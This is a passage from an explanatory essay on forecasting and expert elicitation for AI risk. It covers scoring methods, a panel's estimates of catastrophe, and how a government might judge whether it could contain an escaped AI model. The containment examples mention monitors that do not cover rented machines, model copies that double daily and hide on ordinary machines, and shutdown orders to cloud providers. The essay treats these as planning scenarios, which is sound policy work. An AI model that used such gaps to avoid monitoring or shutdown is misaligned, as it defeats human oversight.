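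The panel's estimates of catastrophe are as hard to check as the tournament's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Catastrophe again means the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Forecasts of smaller harms are more likely to get an answer. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

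### A solved problem and a restricted model

Two of the panel's other forecasts have already met events that seem to settle them, until one reads the questions closely.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A survey that closed in September 2025 asked panelists how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecasts were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. About a year after the survey, AInauten's *OpenAI's sly mathematical breakthrough sends a chill through academia* reported that OpenAI had solved one.

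OpenAI's solution meets the ordinary sense of the question, but the criteria also required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Judging what would have happened without AI is not easy, because AInauten describes a last-minute sprint against a competing team. If that team was close to a solution that did not depend on AI, the criterion might not be met.

It is less clear whether a solution must be officially recognized by each date. Many panelists with low forecasts evidently thought so, and argued that the minimum two-year wait between publication and a prize made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. On that reading, a solution from 2026 cannot count by the end of 2027, although it could by 2030. If a correct solution that needed AI is enough, all three questions have already resolved as yes.

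In that case, the median expert's Brier score would be 0.81 for the 2027 question, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. Quoting only the 60 percent for 2040 would make the panel look quite accurate, while quoting only the 10 percent for 2027 would make it look badly wrong. Both numbers reflect the same expectation that success would probably take much longer than it did.

A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), could still be open because it requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A correct proof would not count until a journal published it, and might never count if mathematicians had guided the AI.

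In the other forecast, made in May and June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

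The institute ruled, correctly given the wording, that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Panelists who expected a restriction later argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it, and the directive fits that argument.

The directive is more informative about preparedness, though, than the unresolved question. It showed that a government had found a legal power to cut off access to a leading AI model and was willing to use it, but not whether it could have stopped the release or could shut down copies already running on other companies' machines. An organiser who wants to know about containment should ask about those powers separately.

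## Scoring and checking judgments without a known answer

When the true answer will come late or never, organisers can use *intersubjective scoring*, which compares each expert's answer with other people's judgments. This gives experts a reason to work hard on the question, but the score is only as reliable as those judgments. Organisers can also check an expert's answers against each other, earlier events and the results of exercises, without needing other experts' opinions.

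### Paying experts to predict another panel

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with good track records and dividing them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes. If the other group is skilled and hard-working, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the right answer.

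But forecasters can also win without doing any research. The team imagine three forecasters who get a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They win if they all research the question and say 500 million, but also if they all just say zero. To rule out the second outcome, the forecasters must know that at least one of them will do the research anyway, and they must expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer.

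The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after months of discussion. A member of one group could not have predicted the other group's median just by thinking harder about AI.

Another problem is that experts earn more by ignoring private information, such as a report the other team has not seen. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams because someone on the other team will then probably find the same information. If each person has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, a team of 50 has a 0.5 percent chance of missing it, while a team of ten has a 35 percent chance. If the report describes a classified exercise, the other team may have no chance of finding it, so the method could discourage officials from using what they alone know.

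The first experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately, the second competed for $100 prizes by coming close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter.

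The first two groups were almost equally accurate. Their median error scores, in standard deviations, were −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the lottery group (lower is better). On a second measure, which covered each forecaster's whole range instead of just the central estimate, the people predicting superforecasters did slightly worse (−0.51) than those rewarded for accuracy (−0.61).

This is good evidence that the prize encourages effort. However, the participants were predicting the judgments of a panel of superforecasters, who had a strong reason to be right because they were competing for accuracy on events less than four weeks away. Neither group has that reason when a question never resolves.

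In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Each forecaster earned more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, although the teams had not communicated.

The teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but reported deaths had reached almost 317,000 by late September. The policy rankings could still be sound, because an error in the total may affect every policy similarly. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under the 12 policies a government did not choose, so the teams' agreement is most of the evidence for the rankings.

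In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but estimated that the difference was typically only about 15 percent.

### The Bayesian truth serum

An organiser can ask each expert for an opinion and a prediction of how the rest of the panel will answer, instead of using a second group. In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the *Bayesian truth serum*, a way of scoring these answers. It rewards people for choosing an answer that is more common than the panel predicted, and for predicting the panel's answers well.

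For a question with two possible answers, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of the panel that choose each one, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ an expert's predictions of those shares. If the expert chooses answer 1, the score is:

ln(*s*₁/*g*₁) + *α* × [*s*₁ ln(*p*₁/*s*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*p*₂/*s*₂)]

Here *g*₁ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer 1, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The part in square brackets is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

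Suppose 40 percent of a panel call preparedness adequate, but every member predicted that 25 percent would. The first part of the score is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for those who said "adequate" and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for those who said "not adequate". Everyone also loses 0.05 for the poor prediction if *α* is 1.

Experts should expect a higher score for answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence of what others think. An expert who thinks preparedness is adequate has some evidence that others agree, because they have probably seen similar facts. That expert should therefore expect "adequate" to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts, which gives it the higher expected score. The same reasoning applies to an expert who thinks preparedness is inadequate.

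The argument requires a large panel whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and expect one another to be honest. Later researchers developed a version for small groups without shared starting beliefs. Experts may also find the scoring hard to follow. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many mechanisms that came after Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

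Even if it works perfectly, the truth serum rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so an expert who believes a false report about the government's monitoring can still earn a high score.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two responses to infer the correct answer. Their rule chooses whichever answer is more popular than the panel predicted. In the example, 40 percent say "adequate" but the panel predicted 25 percent, so the rule picks "adequate" even though 60 percent of the panel disagree.

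To see why this might work, suppose 40 percent of such a panel would say "adequate" if society were prepared, and 15 percent would say so if it were not. The experts know both figures but not whether society is prepared. If on average they give preparedness a probability of 0.4, their average prediction will be that 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 15 = 25 percent of the panel will say "adequate". The actual share will be close to either 40 or 15 percent, and a share near 40 percent would show that society is prepared.

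The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule correctly picks it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of modern artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge. On items where people also stated their confidence, the rule made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

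The art results show how the surprisingly popular rule can help a panel that is too cautious. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, and a majority recognised this only 10 percent of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works were rare, and a majority vote counted that shared knowledge once for each voter. The rule lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 to about 25 percent.

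Success on these questions may not carry over to preparedness, because perhaps nobody on a preparedness panel knows whether the authorities could contain an escaped model, whereas somebody in a large group knows that Harrisburg is the capital. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest asking the more modest question of what is more likely "given current evidence".

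The rule also needs experts who can predict how opinions would differ between a prepared and an unprepared society, but they have experience of one society at most and do not know which kind it is. If they misjudge who is on the panel, that error can be wrongly counted as evidence. Suppose 40 of 100 members are government officials who all defend their agencies by answering "adequate", while everyone assumed there were only 25 officials. "Adequate" would then be surprisingly popular because the panel had more officials than expected.

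In a small panel, a few experts can also change the result. With ten experts, a 40 percent share is four people. If two of them changed their answers, the share would fall to 20 percent, below the predicted 25 percent, and the rule would give "not adequate".

### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

The common objection to intersubjective scores is that they can reward an error everyone shares. The simplest such scores, *proxy scores*, measure the squared distance between an expert's probability and the panel's combined estimate. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains that this assumes the combined estimate is unbiased. It also describes *surrogate scoring*, which assumes the estimate is biased and tries to model the bias. Modeling the bias is difficult when few of the panel's questions have resolved.

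The tournament shows how proxy scores can mislead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025. A participant who also said 2.3 percent would have had a perfect proxy score of 0 when measured against the superforecasters, but a very poor Brier score of 0.95. One who said 60 percent would have had a much worse proxy score of 0.33, but a much better Brier score of 0.16.

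The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting what others thought gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this skill indicates good judgment in general, their lower estimates deserve more trust.

The early results do not support that interpretation, because participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

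Better predictions of the group's answers could instead come from the habit of assuming that other people think as we do. Suppose 80 of 100 participants put a risk at 1 percent, 20 put it at 15 percent, and everyone predicts that the group's median will match their own answer. The median is 1 percent, so the less worried participants predict it perfectly and the others miss by 14 percentage points. If the organiser had invited 80 worried people and 20 unworried ones, the worried people would have predicted better, whatever the true risk.

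Consistent with this explanation, Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 article on the tournament that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. Skill at predicting the panel's forecasts is a poor reason to prefer the lower estimates, though none of this shows that those estimates are wrong.

### A share of the panel is not a probability

Using a panel's future opinion to settle a question can also confuse the people who report the results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave its members three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress.

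The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent *chance* of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate forecast to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of victory.

The blogger titotal then set out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose an expert believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. The average share the expert should expect is:

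0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 percent

The survey scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36 percent, even though the expert's probability is 23 percent. The discrepancy is even larger when we infer a probability from an answer. An expert who answered 23 percent, with the same expectations about the panel, would believe there was only about a 4 percent chance of rapid progress, because 0.043 × 90 + 0.957 × 20 is about 23.

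The two numbers are guaranteed to match only if the expert expects the whole panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise. An expert might reasonably expect that much agreement about whether a volcano erupted, but not about which of three long descriptions fits AI progress. Some respondents may also have given a probability by mistake, as one superforecaster admitted doing. The average of 23 percent could therefore mix answers to different questions.

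By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Team members defended the question because it lets them score forecasts that would otherwise depend on someone's opinion. They also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings. That claim seems fair, since the error concerned one of 18 questions, though readers were especially likely to quote that one.

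Titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability directly and then add questions about the panel for scoring. An organiser could ask, "How likely is it that society will be adequately prepared in 2030?" and separately, "If it is, what share of this panel will say so?" The second answer shows how much the expert trusts the panel to recognise adequate preparation.

### Checking whether an expert's answers are consistent

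Some mistakes can be found by comparing an expert's own probabilities, without anyone else's opinion. If an expert gives timely detection a probability of 0.6 and effective containment 0.7, the probability of both must be at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3. If the expert says 0.2, at least one of the three probabilities is wrong.

Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a measure of how serious such errors are, the distance between an expert's answers and the nearest consistent set. Here the nearest set is about 0.57 for detection, 0.67 for containment and 0.23 for both together. The organiser squares the difference between each of the expert's answers and the matching number in this set, adds the three squares and takes the square root, which gives a distance of 0.06. If the expert had given the same answers for detection and containment but 0.05 for both together, the distance would be 0.14.

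An organiser can use a long questionnaire to check whether each expert's answers are consistent. For example, the chance of an uncontained incident by 2035 cannot be lower than the chance by 2030, and the chance of failure from any cause cannot be lower than the chance of failure from missing legal powers. Placing related questions far apart helps, because experts who see them together will make their answers consistent. Software that forces answers to add up to 100 percent also hides inconsistencies. The Good Judgment Project's website did this, so researchers could not use such errors to identify its better forecasters.

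An inconsistency shows that at least one of an expert's answers is wrong, but not which one. The organiser should show the expert the conflict and ask for a revision rather than adjust the answers to the nearest consistent numbers, which may not be what the expert believes. Passing every check doesn't show that the answers are right. A, B and C each have perfectly consistent opinions, yet they disagree widely about whether preparedness is adequate.

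### Earlier questions that should change the main answer

A *conditional tree* connects a distant question to events that will resolve sooner. Experts estimate how likely each earlier event is and how they would answer the main question if it did or did not happen. The organiser then keeps the events that would change the main answer most.

Suppose an expert gives a 0.5 probability that the authorities could contain a serious AI incident in 2035. The organiser considers three events that might happen by the end of 2027.

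| Earlier event | Probability | Containment if it happens | Containment if it does not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law lets an agency order cloud providers to shut down machines | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| The authorities fail to contain a minor escape | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| A new AI model passes a certain test of dangerous capabilities | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

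The average change in the main estimate weights each possible change by its probability. For the law, it is 0.40 × 0.24 + 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.19. A failed response to a minor escape would change the estimate much more, but it is so unlikely that the expert will probably learn little from the question. The capability test is nearly certain to resolve as yes, and either result would hardly change the estimate.

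The organiser can then add a second level. The expert might give the agency a 0.7 chance of succeeding in its first exercise with the new power if the law passes. Success would raise the probability of containment from 0.74 to 0.86, and failure would lower it to 0.46.

The best questions for a panel are often those on which its members disagree. Such questions may still resolve little of the disagreement, as the cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project showed. Organisers could reward people for finding better questions. Karger and colleagues (2022) suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict which questions other forecasters will judge most informative, although that brings back the risk of shared error.

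Conditional trees let an organiser check whether experts change their minds as they said they would. For example, an expert might estimate 0.5 now and 0.74 if a certain law passes. If the law passes and the expert still says 0.5, the organiser can ask whether other news offset the law's effect or whether the 0.74 was careless. The tree cannot show that 0.74 was the right estimate, because that is also a judgment.

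It also does not show what the law would achieve. Karger and colleagues make the same point about mask mandates in their work on reciprocal scoring. A government is more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so an expert could expect more deaths under a mandate even if they believe mandates save lives. A shutdown law might likewise pass only after a frightening incident. To learn about the law's effect, the organiser should ask experts to assume that the government adopts it immediately and that nothing else changes at first.

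### Exercises and audits

An exercise can replace part of a judgment with an observation. Suppose A expects monitors to catch 95 percent of simulated incidents and C expects them to catch 30 percent. The organiser runs five unannounced tests, and the monitors catch two. If the tests are independent, that result is about 270 times as likely under C's estimate as under A's.

Exercises are better at exposing common failures than at proving that failures are rare. If monitors caught all of 20 simulated incidents, their true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent, because monitors with that failure rate would catch 20 in a row about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. No government will run 300 national exercises, but it could test individual steps, such as reaching a cloud provider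 at night, that many times.

A simulated incident may also be easier than a real one. Staff who know the date will be at their desks, and the organisers may not anticipate what a capable AI system would try. A failed exercise is therefore usually stronger evidence than a successful one, unless something artificial in the simulation caused the failure.

An audit checks whether the people, equipment and legal powers needed for a response exist. One missing item can make a response impossible if nothing else could replace it. A complete set shows only that a response is possible, since the staff may never have worked together.

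Audits can also catch mistakes that an entire panel shares, which intersubjective scores cannot. A lawyer can check B's claim that no agency has the power to order a shutdown, and an engineer can check C's claim that the monitors do not cover rented machines. If the lawyer finds that an existing law grants that power, B's main reason for doubting containment is false, even if every other expert on the panel believed it too.

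## Whether to combine at all, and how to report disagreement

A, B and C may still give very different probabilities after an audit has corrected the panel's factual mistakes. The organiser can combine the probabilities into one number, or give the government all three and explain why they differ. Some experienced practitioners prefer the second option.

### The case against a single number

*When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996), a paper on climate policy, argues that when opinions are hard to combine, analysts should try another kind of analysis instead of looking for a better formula. Keith thinks analysts too often work as if for a benevolent world dictator who will weigh every cost and benefit at once. In practice, many people make separate decisions. The panel's average of 0.49 is of little use to either an agency that would order cloud providers to shut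 down an escaped AI model or the developer's security team. The agency needs to know what could make the order fail, and the security team needs to know which machines nobody monitors.

A combined estimate can also describe something no expert believes. Morgan warns of this in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* for cases where experts rely on very different models of the science. Suppose one expert thinks an escaped AI model could run only in a few large data centres and would be gone in 2 days, while another thinks it could hide on ordinary machines for 10 days. The average is 6 days, which neither expects. A response team staffed for 6 days would stay four days too long if the first expert is right and leave four days too early if the second is.

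Morgan's firmest advice is never to combine experts' distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day, starting from one, and one expert estimates that this will last 2 days while another estimates 10. Their estimates give 4 and 1,024 copies, which average 514, whereas averaging the days first gives only 64. Pooling the experts' whole distributions would avoid this error, because 2 and 10 days would both remain possible. But pooling each of a model's inputs separately could still mix incompatible answers from different experts.

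How organisers recruit experts is another reason for caution. Morgan wants a panel to include every major school of thought rather than be a representative sample. The number of people from each school then reflects the organiser's choices, which makes equal weights hard to defend. The panel of three has one optimist and two doubters. With one optimist and one doubter, its average would be 0.59 instead of 0.49.

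*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests analysing separately how each expert's judgments affect the assessment. If the recommendation is the same for every expert, there is no need to combine their judgments.

### Why someone still has to weigh the views

If the recommendation does change, the government still has to decide whether to pay for a new response team, and either choice gives some experts' views more influence than others'. If the organiser refuses to combine the estimates, the minister has to weight them instead, and may do so without noticing, perhaps by siding with the most recent or most confident adviser. If the minister states the weights, other people can challenge them. The objections to a single number are therefore more convincing as advice about what to publish than about how to decide.

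Jackson and colleagues describe a middle course for AI risk models, in which several models with different assumptions are maintained and their results compared. Similar results increase confidence, and differences help show which assumptions matter most. The models may also support the same decision even if their numbers differ. For example, one might estimate the expected annual damage at 1 billion pounds and another at 50 billion, while both rank new shutdown powers above better monitoring. A government could then choose which to fund first without knowing which estimate was right.

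They also suggest averaging the models' results. Weather forecasters do this with weights based on each model's predictive skill, but such weights are harder to set for AI catastrophes because there are no outcomes to learn them from.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

A wide combined range can mean that every expert is unsure, or that each is fairly sure of something different. The variance of an equally weighted linear pool separates the two:

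total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose two panels of three experts estimate how many hours it would take to shut down every copy of an escaped model. On the first panel, all three experts expect 48 hours, each with a standard deviation of 28. On the second, they expect 24, 48 and 72 hours, each with a standard deviation of 20. If each panel's estimates are combined with equal weights, both panels have a mean of 48 hours and a standard deviation of 28. The second panel's combined variance is 784, or 28², of which 400 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 384 from the differences between their means. The first panel needs better evidence, perhaps from a shutdown exercise, while the second should first find out why its members disagree.

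The formula also works for yes/no questions, where an expert who gives a probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For A, B and C, whose exact probabilities are 0.9025, 0.285 and 0.285, the average of the experts' own variances is 0.165 and the variance of their probabilities is 0.085, so disagreement accounts for about a third of the total variance.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to forecasts of the American economy. Economists gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each quantity, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming rapid progress by 2030. They also gave the probability of rapid progress. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the distributions.

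| Economists' forecasts | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60% | 40% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2030 | 86% | 14% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 81% | 19% |

Combining the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 hides little disagreement. The pooled standard deviation was 1.49 percentage points, and it would have been 1.37 if all the forecasts had shared the same mean. Combining hides more disagreement in the 2050 labour force forecasts, especially those from AI industry and policy experts, where disagreement made up 62 percent of the variance. A preparedness panel could be as divided as those AI experts, so the economists' results may not apply to it.

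The researchers then split the disagreement into two sources. Differences over the likelihood of rapid AI progress accounted for only 0.3 percent of the total variance in GDP growth for 2030, while differences over growth at a given pace of progress accounted for 16.1 percent. Most of the disagreement would therefore have remained even if the economists had agreed about AI progress. An organiser could use the same method to learn whether a preparedness panel disagrees more about how capable AI will become or about how well institutions would respond.

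These percentages are approximate. Karger and colleagues discarded the answers of 11 to 21 percent of economists, depending on the question, because they gave inconsistent distributions. They also acknowledge that people may have interpreted "rapid progress" differently, in which case some disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about the economy.

Experts' own uncertainty may also be larger than they report. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* argues that standard methods can understate it, because ambiguous knowledge doesn't always fit into probabilities. Overconfidence has a similar effect. If every expert's range were half as wide as it should be, their own variances should be four times as large, and a 50-50 split between experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other would become 80-20.

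### When more preparation stops being worthwhile

Whether to call preparedness "inadequate" depends on what a mistake would cost as well as on the probability. A government can pay for preparation it did not need, or go without preparation it did need. Let *C* be the cost of the first mistake, *L* the cost of the second, and *p* the probability that preparedness is already adequate. The expected cost of preparing further is *pC*, and the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*L*. More preparation is worthwhile if *pC* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if:

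*p* < *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* = *L*/*C*

If going without needed preparation is as bad as preparing unnecessarily, the government should stop preparing once its preparation is more likely than not to be adequate. If going without is nine times as bad, the government should continue until *p*, the probability that its preparation is adequate, reaches 0.9.

For example, suppose a new response team costs 200 million pounds. There is a 10 percent chance of a serious AI incident during the team's lifetime, and an incident that the authorities failed to contain would cost 20 billion. If preparedness is inadequate, the team has a 50 percent chance of making it adequate, so it would save an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 billion = 1 billion pounds, or 800 million after subtracting its cost. *L* is therefore 800 million, *C* is 200 million, *k* is 4, and the government should fund the team if *p* is below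 0.8.

The panel's median, arithmetic mean and logarithmic pool are 0.29, 0.49 and 0.53, so all three support funding the team. The choice between them would matter only if *k* were between about 0.4 and 1.14, the odds for the lowest and highest figures. A, at 0.90, would reject the team when *k* is 4. If *k* were 10, A would support it too, and the whole panel would agree on the decision despite disagreeing about the probability.

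If the government funds the team and starts from the arithmetic mean, the probability of adequacy rises from 0.49 to about 0.75, because the team has an even chance of fixing whatever is wrong. A second programme also costs 200 million but has only a 25 percent chance of fixing any remaining problem. It would save 500 million on average if preparedness were still inadequate, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.6. The government should therefore not fund it. B and C would agree, since each would now put the probability at 0.64.

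The result depends on the estimated damage, which is very uncertain. If an uncontained incident would cost 40 billion pounds instead of 20 billion, the cut-off for the first team rises from 0.8 to 0.9. As with the adequacy threshold, the government should settle on these cost estimates before it sees the panel's probabilities.

By this arithmetic, a government might reasonably call preparedness inadequate even when experts give it a 75 percent chance of being adequate. Many people would take that verdict to mean that the experts expected failure, so the government should publish the probability and the cost ratio with it.

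### Ways to report disagreement

Organisers have several ways to show what a single number leaves out.

| Format | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert's answer, with reasons | Shows whether the panel is split or merely unsure, and why | Busy officials may pick the answer they like |
| Results by expert group | Shows whether profession or employer matters | Can make groups look more united than they are |
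| Minority statements | Preserves an argument that an average would bury | Can make one person's view look as common as the majority's |
| Results under several combining rules | Shows whether the choice of rule changes the decision | Leaves out the reasons |
| Standard words for probability or confidence | Quick to read | People interpret the words differently |

An organiser who publishes group medians should also publish the spread around each, because medians don't show how much a group's members disagree. Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with those within them. The economists' median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid was 3.5 percent, and the AI experts' was 5.3 percent, but a quarter of the AI experts forecast 3.1 percent or less, which is below the economists' median.

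Minority statements are most useful when one person knows something the others do not. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents suggest, and that elicitation can record a view held by only one or two people. Its participants also wanted an "I don't know" or "outside my expertise" option, which they considered very different from "very low confidence". A preparedness panel should offer this option too, because otherwise a lawyer's guess about monitoring software could be mistaken for informed doubt.

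The formats work better together. For the panel of three, the organiser could write:

The experts put the probability of adequate preparedness at 0.90, 0.29 and 0.29. One doubts that any agency has the power to order a shutdown, and another doubts that monitors cover rented machines. The median is 0.29, the arithmetic mean 0.49 and the logarithmic pool 0.53. At the government's cost ratio of 4, any of these combined estimates would justify funding the response team, but the first expert's estimate alone would not.

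An official can read this in under a minute and see what to investigate next.

### When words replace numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent. It also rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how much experts agree.

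These terms can be too coarse to guide a decision. If the response team is worthwhile only when the probability of adequate preparedness is below 0.8, a rating of "likely" doesn't settle whether to have one, since it could mean 0.7 or 0.95. The confidence scale also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty that the variance formula separates, because confidence can be low either when evidence is scarce or when there is plenty of evidence but experts disagree about it.

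Readers often miss the definitions as well. In experiments across 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public typically took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term improved their understanding.

Experts have the same difficulty when nobody defines the words. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to terms proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some advisers used "likely" for probabilities that others called "not likely".

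A body like the IPCC could also play down the more worrying estimates. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of one organisation to compare independent AI risk models. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. AI companies and governments would have similar reasons to press for reassuring conclusions.

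### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments nominated members of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report controlled its content. They did not recommend particular policies or combine their opinions into an overall verdict on preparedness.

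The writers mostly handle disagreement by describing it in prose. For example, they explain that experts differ widely about how likely a loss of control over AI systems is, partly because the experts expect different things of future systems. This preserves the reasons for the disagreement and does not force the contributors into a false consensus.

However, prose alone doesn't show how many experts hold each view or how far apart they are. "Some experts consider this unlikely" could mean five people or fifty, and a probability of 10 percent or 0.1 percent. With more than 100 contributors, the organisers could collect anonymous probabilities for a few well-defined questions and publish them in an appendix, with each person's field and main reason. Governments could then apply their own cost ratios and see whether the disagreement affects what they should do.
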